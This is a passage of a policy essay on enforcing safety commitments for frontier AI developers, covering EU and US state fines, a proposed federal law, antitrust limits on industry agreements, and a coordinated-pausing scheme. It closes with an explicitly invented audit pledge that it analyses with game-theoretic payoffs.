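The European Union has a power that resembles a node's rejection of a block. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. A developer can't avoid these powers by refusing to sign the code of practice. But an investigation takes far longer than a node's check of a block, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime.

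American states rely on smaller fines. California's SB-53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The table compares the largest fines with the income of a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion.

| Law | Fines possible from | Largest fine | Time in which the developer earns this much revenue |
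|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |
| California's SB-53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 10 minutes, then half an hour |

If regulators catch a quarter of violations, the expected EU fine is at most about three days' revenue. A month's head start on a popular model could easily be worth more than that. The power to take a model off the market is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the fine, if companies believe officials would use it. The state fines alone are too small to deter a large developer, although a public finding that the developer broke its own safety rules could drive customers away.

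A law that makes companies follow their published promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB-53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whom thezvi cites, says this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Developers who want a court to enforce a common standard have to put the standard itself in the document the law covers.

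Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the federal law for leading developers that Amodei outlined in his November essay. Developers would assess risks before releasing a model and whenever they began training a new one or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. All leading developers would have to accept embedded evaluators. A developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop training or deployment above certain levels of capability if safety had not kept up, but Amodei doesn't specify those levels.

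The proposed wait is at least four times the 14 days that Anthropic adopted on its own. A company can accept a larger sacrifice when its rivals have to make it too. thezvi quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Congress may settle for less. According to thezvi, a leaked Anthropic draft bill resembled the proposed Frontier Act but was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that passing it would be better than doing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objects that the draft set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Unlike the draft, Amodei argues in the November essay that a federal statute should mainly set a minimum and let states go further.

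He also wants to preserve developers' liability for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with every regulation. Liability may deter a developer from releasing a model that could lead to a lawsuit it can afford to lose, but it is a poor deterrent against risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, since the company can't pay more than it has.

Suppliers of computing power could in principle punish a violation almost as directly as a Bitcoin node does, by refusing to run the violator's models. So far the US government has used the supply of advanced chips mainly against countries, especially China. Suppliers have had little reason to police their largest customers, and an agreement among developers to make them do so would face a legal obstacle.

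### Agreements that antitrust law may forbid

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Serious violations can lead to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. The relevant section covers agreements, so a developer acting alone may delay its model for as long as it likes. A threshold commitment carries more legal risk because each developer promises to hold back only if its rivals promise the same.

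How much risk the developers run depends mostly on what they agree to do. The ratings below are rough judgements, not legal rulings.

| Agreement among developers | Likely antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a common rule | Low | The law protects joint appeals to the government |
| Share test methods and warnings of attacks | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans | It helps each company make a better product |
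| Require a minimum outside audit before release | Moderate | It improves safety but can delay products |
| Cap the speed of training or agree to hold back releases | High | It limits what companies offer customers |
| Persuade suppliers to refuse a developer that won't sign | High | Courts may treat it as a boycott |

A good motive does not make an agreement legal. A society of engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

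Two antitrust cases about car exhaust are closer to an agreement on safety standards. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to introduce them. The companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases were about companies holding one another back. AI developers can make their agreement less like these by letting any developer exceed the standard or adopt it before the agreed start date.

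Even a public offer can carry antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A developer that offered to test its models for longer if its rivals did too would have a much better justification than Valassis had, but its lawyers would still want to review the wording first.

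Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Infobae takes this to mean an antitrust waiver that would let competitors meet. Companies evidently don't need a waiver for every conversation, since three are already planning a standards body and the White House accord commits six to regular meetings. A waiver matters most for limits on the pace of development. Encouragement from officials would not protect companies that agree to such limits, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that unofficial approval gives no immunity. Congress could pass an exemption. As a smaller step, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to sue over a proposed plan, but the answer does not bind private plaintiffs.

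### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose an arrangement in which the discovery of a dangerous ability in one model affects every developer. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or auditors, test models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
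4. Researchers analyse the dangerous ability and put safety measures in place.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The third step makes it easier for a developer to be honest about its test results. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model and pauses alone may lose its lead, so it has reason to run weak tests or explain away the result. If its rivals must also stop related work, it loses much less by reporting what it found.

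Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who makes developers pause.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The developer keeps the failed test to itself |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other participants | A participant breaks it, or a court finds it illegal |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all agree to pause if any model fails | Developers outside the group carry on |
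| Legal requirement | The government | The law arrives late or stops at the border |

A shared auditor is the most interesting option for a small group of companies. It applies the same test to everyone, and it can tell the others that a model has failed without revealing trade secrets. But a single mistake by the auditor can make every developer pause. If it tests two models a year from each of six developers and wrongly fails 2% of safe models, the chance that all six pause needlessly is about 22% each year (1 − 0.98¹²). The group would need a quick retest before the pause spread from one developer to the rest.

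The scheme does not solve the problem of getting developers to join. A failed test triggers a pause regardless of how many developers have signed, so the first to sign could end up pausing alone. A threshold commitment could solve this problem. Alaga and Schuett regard antitrust law as a particular obstacle. A joint pause is close to the riskiest kind of agreement in the table above, so an audit is a safer place for developers to start.

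### A threshold pledge on outside audits

The terms below are invented to illustrate how the pieces could be combined. Nobody has proposed them to the companies. The payoffs come from the dilemma version of the six-developer example.

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Standard | At least 30 days before offering a new model to any customer, a developer gives an outside auditor the exact version it will release. It publishes the auditor's report on the day of release. |
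| Auditor | An administrator draws the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms and pays it from a common fund |
| Threshold | Five of six named developers |
| Closing date | 30 June 2027; signatures are final, but count only if the Justice Department has by then said that it doesn't intend to sue |
| Readiness audit | By 30 September 2027, each signer takes an existing model through the whole procedure. Anyone who admits a problem has until 30 November to fix it. |
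| Activation | 1 January 2028, if at least five signers have passed; otherwise the pledge releases everyone |
| Deposit | Each signer deposits a sum worth 2 in the example, and forfeits it for a false declaration of readiness or a proven breach |
| Exit | Six months' public notice. If fewer than five signers would remain, the pledge ends for all of them on the day the departure takes effect. |

The standard is deliberately narrow because dates and missing reports are easy to check. Comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change if even one number in the model changes, can show whether the developer released the version it had submitted. This check requires access to the developer's live systems, which an embedded evaluator could have. The pledge doesn't require the auditor to declare the model safe, so it avoids the question on which METR and Anthropic differed. The six companies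 in the White House accord are due to have hired auditors by 31 December 2026, so most of the likely signers would not be starting from nothing.

If five developers sign and the sixth refuses, the pledge still takes effect. Each signer gets 2.5 and the holdout gets 5, which is more than the 3.5 it would get by joining. The pledge therefore gives the holdout no reason to join, but it might still do so if enough buyers chose audited developers instead. Each signer could advertise its audits to hospitals and banks, but the signers should not jointly ask customers to avoid the holdout, because that would look like a boycott.

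If a second developer refuses, the pledge fails, and the other four have lost only the effort of signing. None of them has paid for a readiness audit yet, because the closing date comes before the audits.

Suppose exactly five developers sign, and one declares itself ready without intending to submit its models. If the readiness audit misses this, the developer gets a benefit of 4 from the other adopters without complying itself, compared with a net benefit of 2.5 for complying. If the audit catches it and it then complies, it gets the same 2.5 as an honest signer, so without a deposit it has nothing to lose by lying.

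The deposit changes this because a developer that lies, is caught and then complies is left with only 0.5 (2.5 − 2). If the readiness audit catches false declarations with probability q, lying has an expected payoff of 4(1 − q) + 0.5q, which is less than 2.5 when q is above about 43%. A rehearsal with a real model, in which the auditor plants a few faults and sees whether staff report them, should achieve a higher detection rate than that. A developer that admits a problem keeps its deposit, so an honest signer that isn't ready has no reason to hide it.

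If the lie succeeds, the four honest signers still get 1.5 each, so they are better off than without the pledge. After activation, a missing report would be obvious, and the violator would lose a deposit of 2 to gain 1.5. Secretly releasing a different version from the one submitted is harder to catch. Since the violator would keep its gain even if caught, the others would have to detect the switch at least 75% of the time (1.5/2) to deter it. A larger deposit would lower the required detection rate but might discourage developers from signing.

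When the pledge has exactly five members, the exit rule keeps each of them pivotal, because a member's payoff would fall from 2.5 to 0 if it left. If all six developers had signed, one could give notice and raise its payoff from 3.5 to 5 six months later, since five members would remain. The notice period at least prevents it from leaving in the week before a release. It also gives the others time to recruit a replacement if a member leaves for reasons of its own.

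Suppose that in 2028 a seventh company builds a model as capable as the signers' and refuses to join. It gets the pledge's benefits without its burdens, and it can release a month sooner. If each of five signers loses 0.8 because customers leave, each still gets 1.7 and has reason to continue. If each loses more than 2.5, they would do better to let the pledge end.

The signers could invite the entrant to join on the same terms and pay for its first audit from the common fund, which would help show that they were not trying to keep newcomers out. They could neither force it to accept nor agree to have their chip suppliers refuse to supply it. If the company sold its model in Europe, the Commission could still demand documents, test the model and have it withdrawn. If it published the weights from a country beyond the reach of American and European law, anyone could download them, and no deposit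 or fine would apply. The signers would then have to judge whether the audits were still worth a month's delay.
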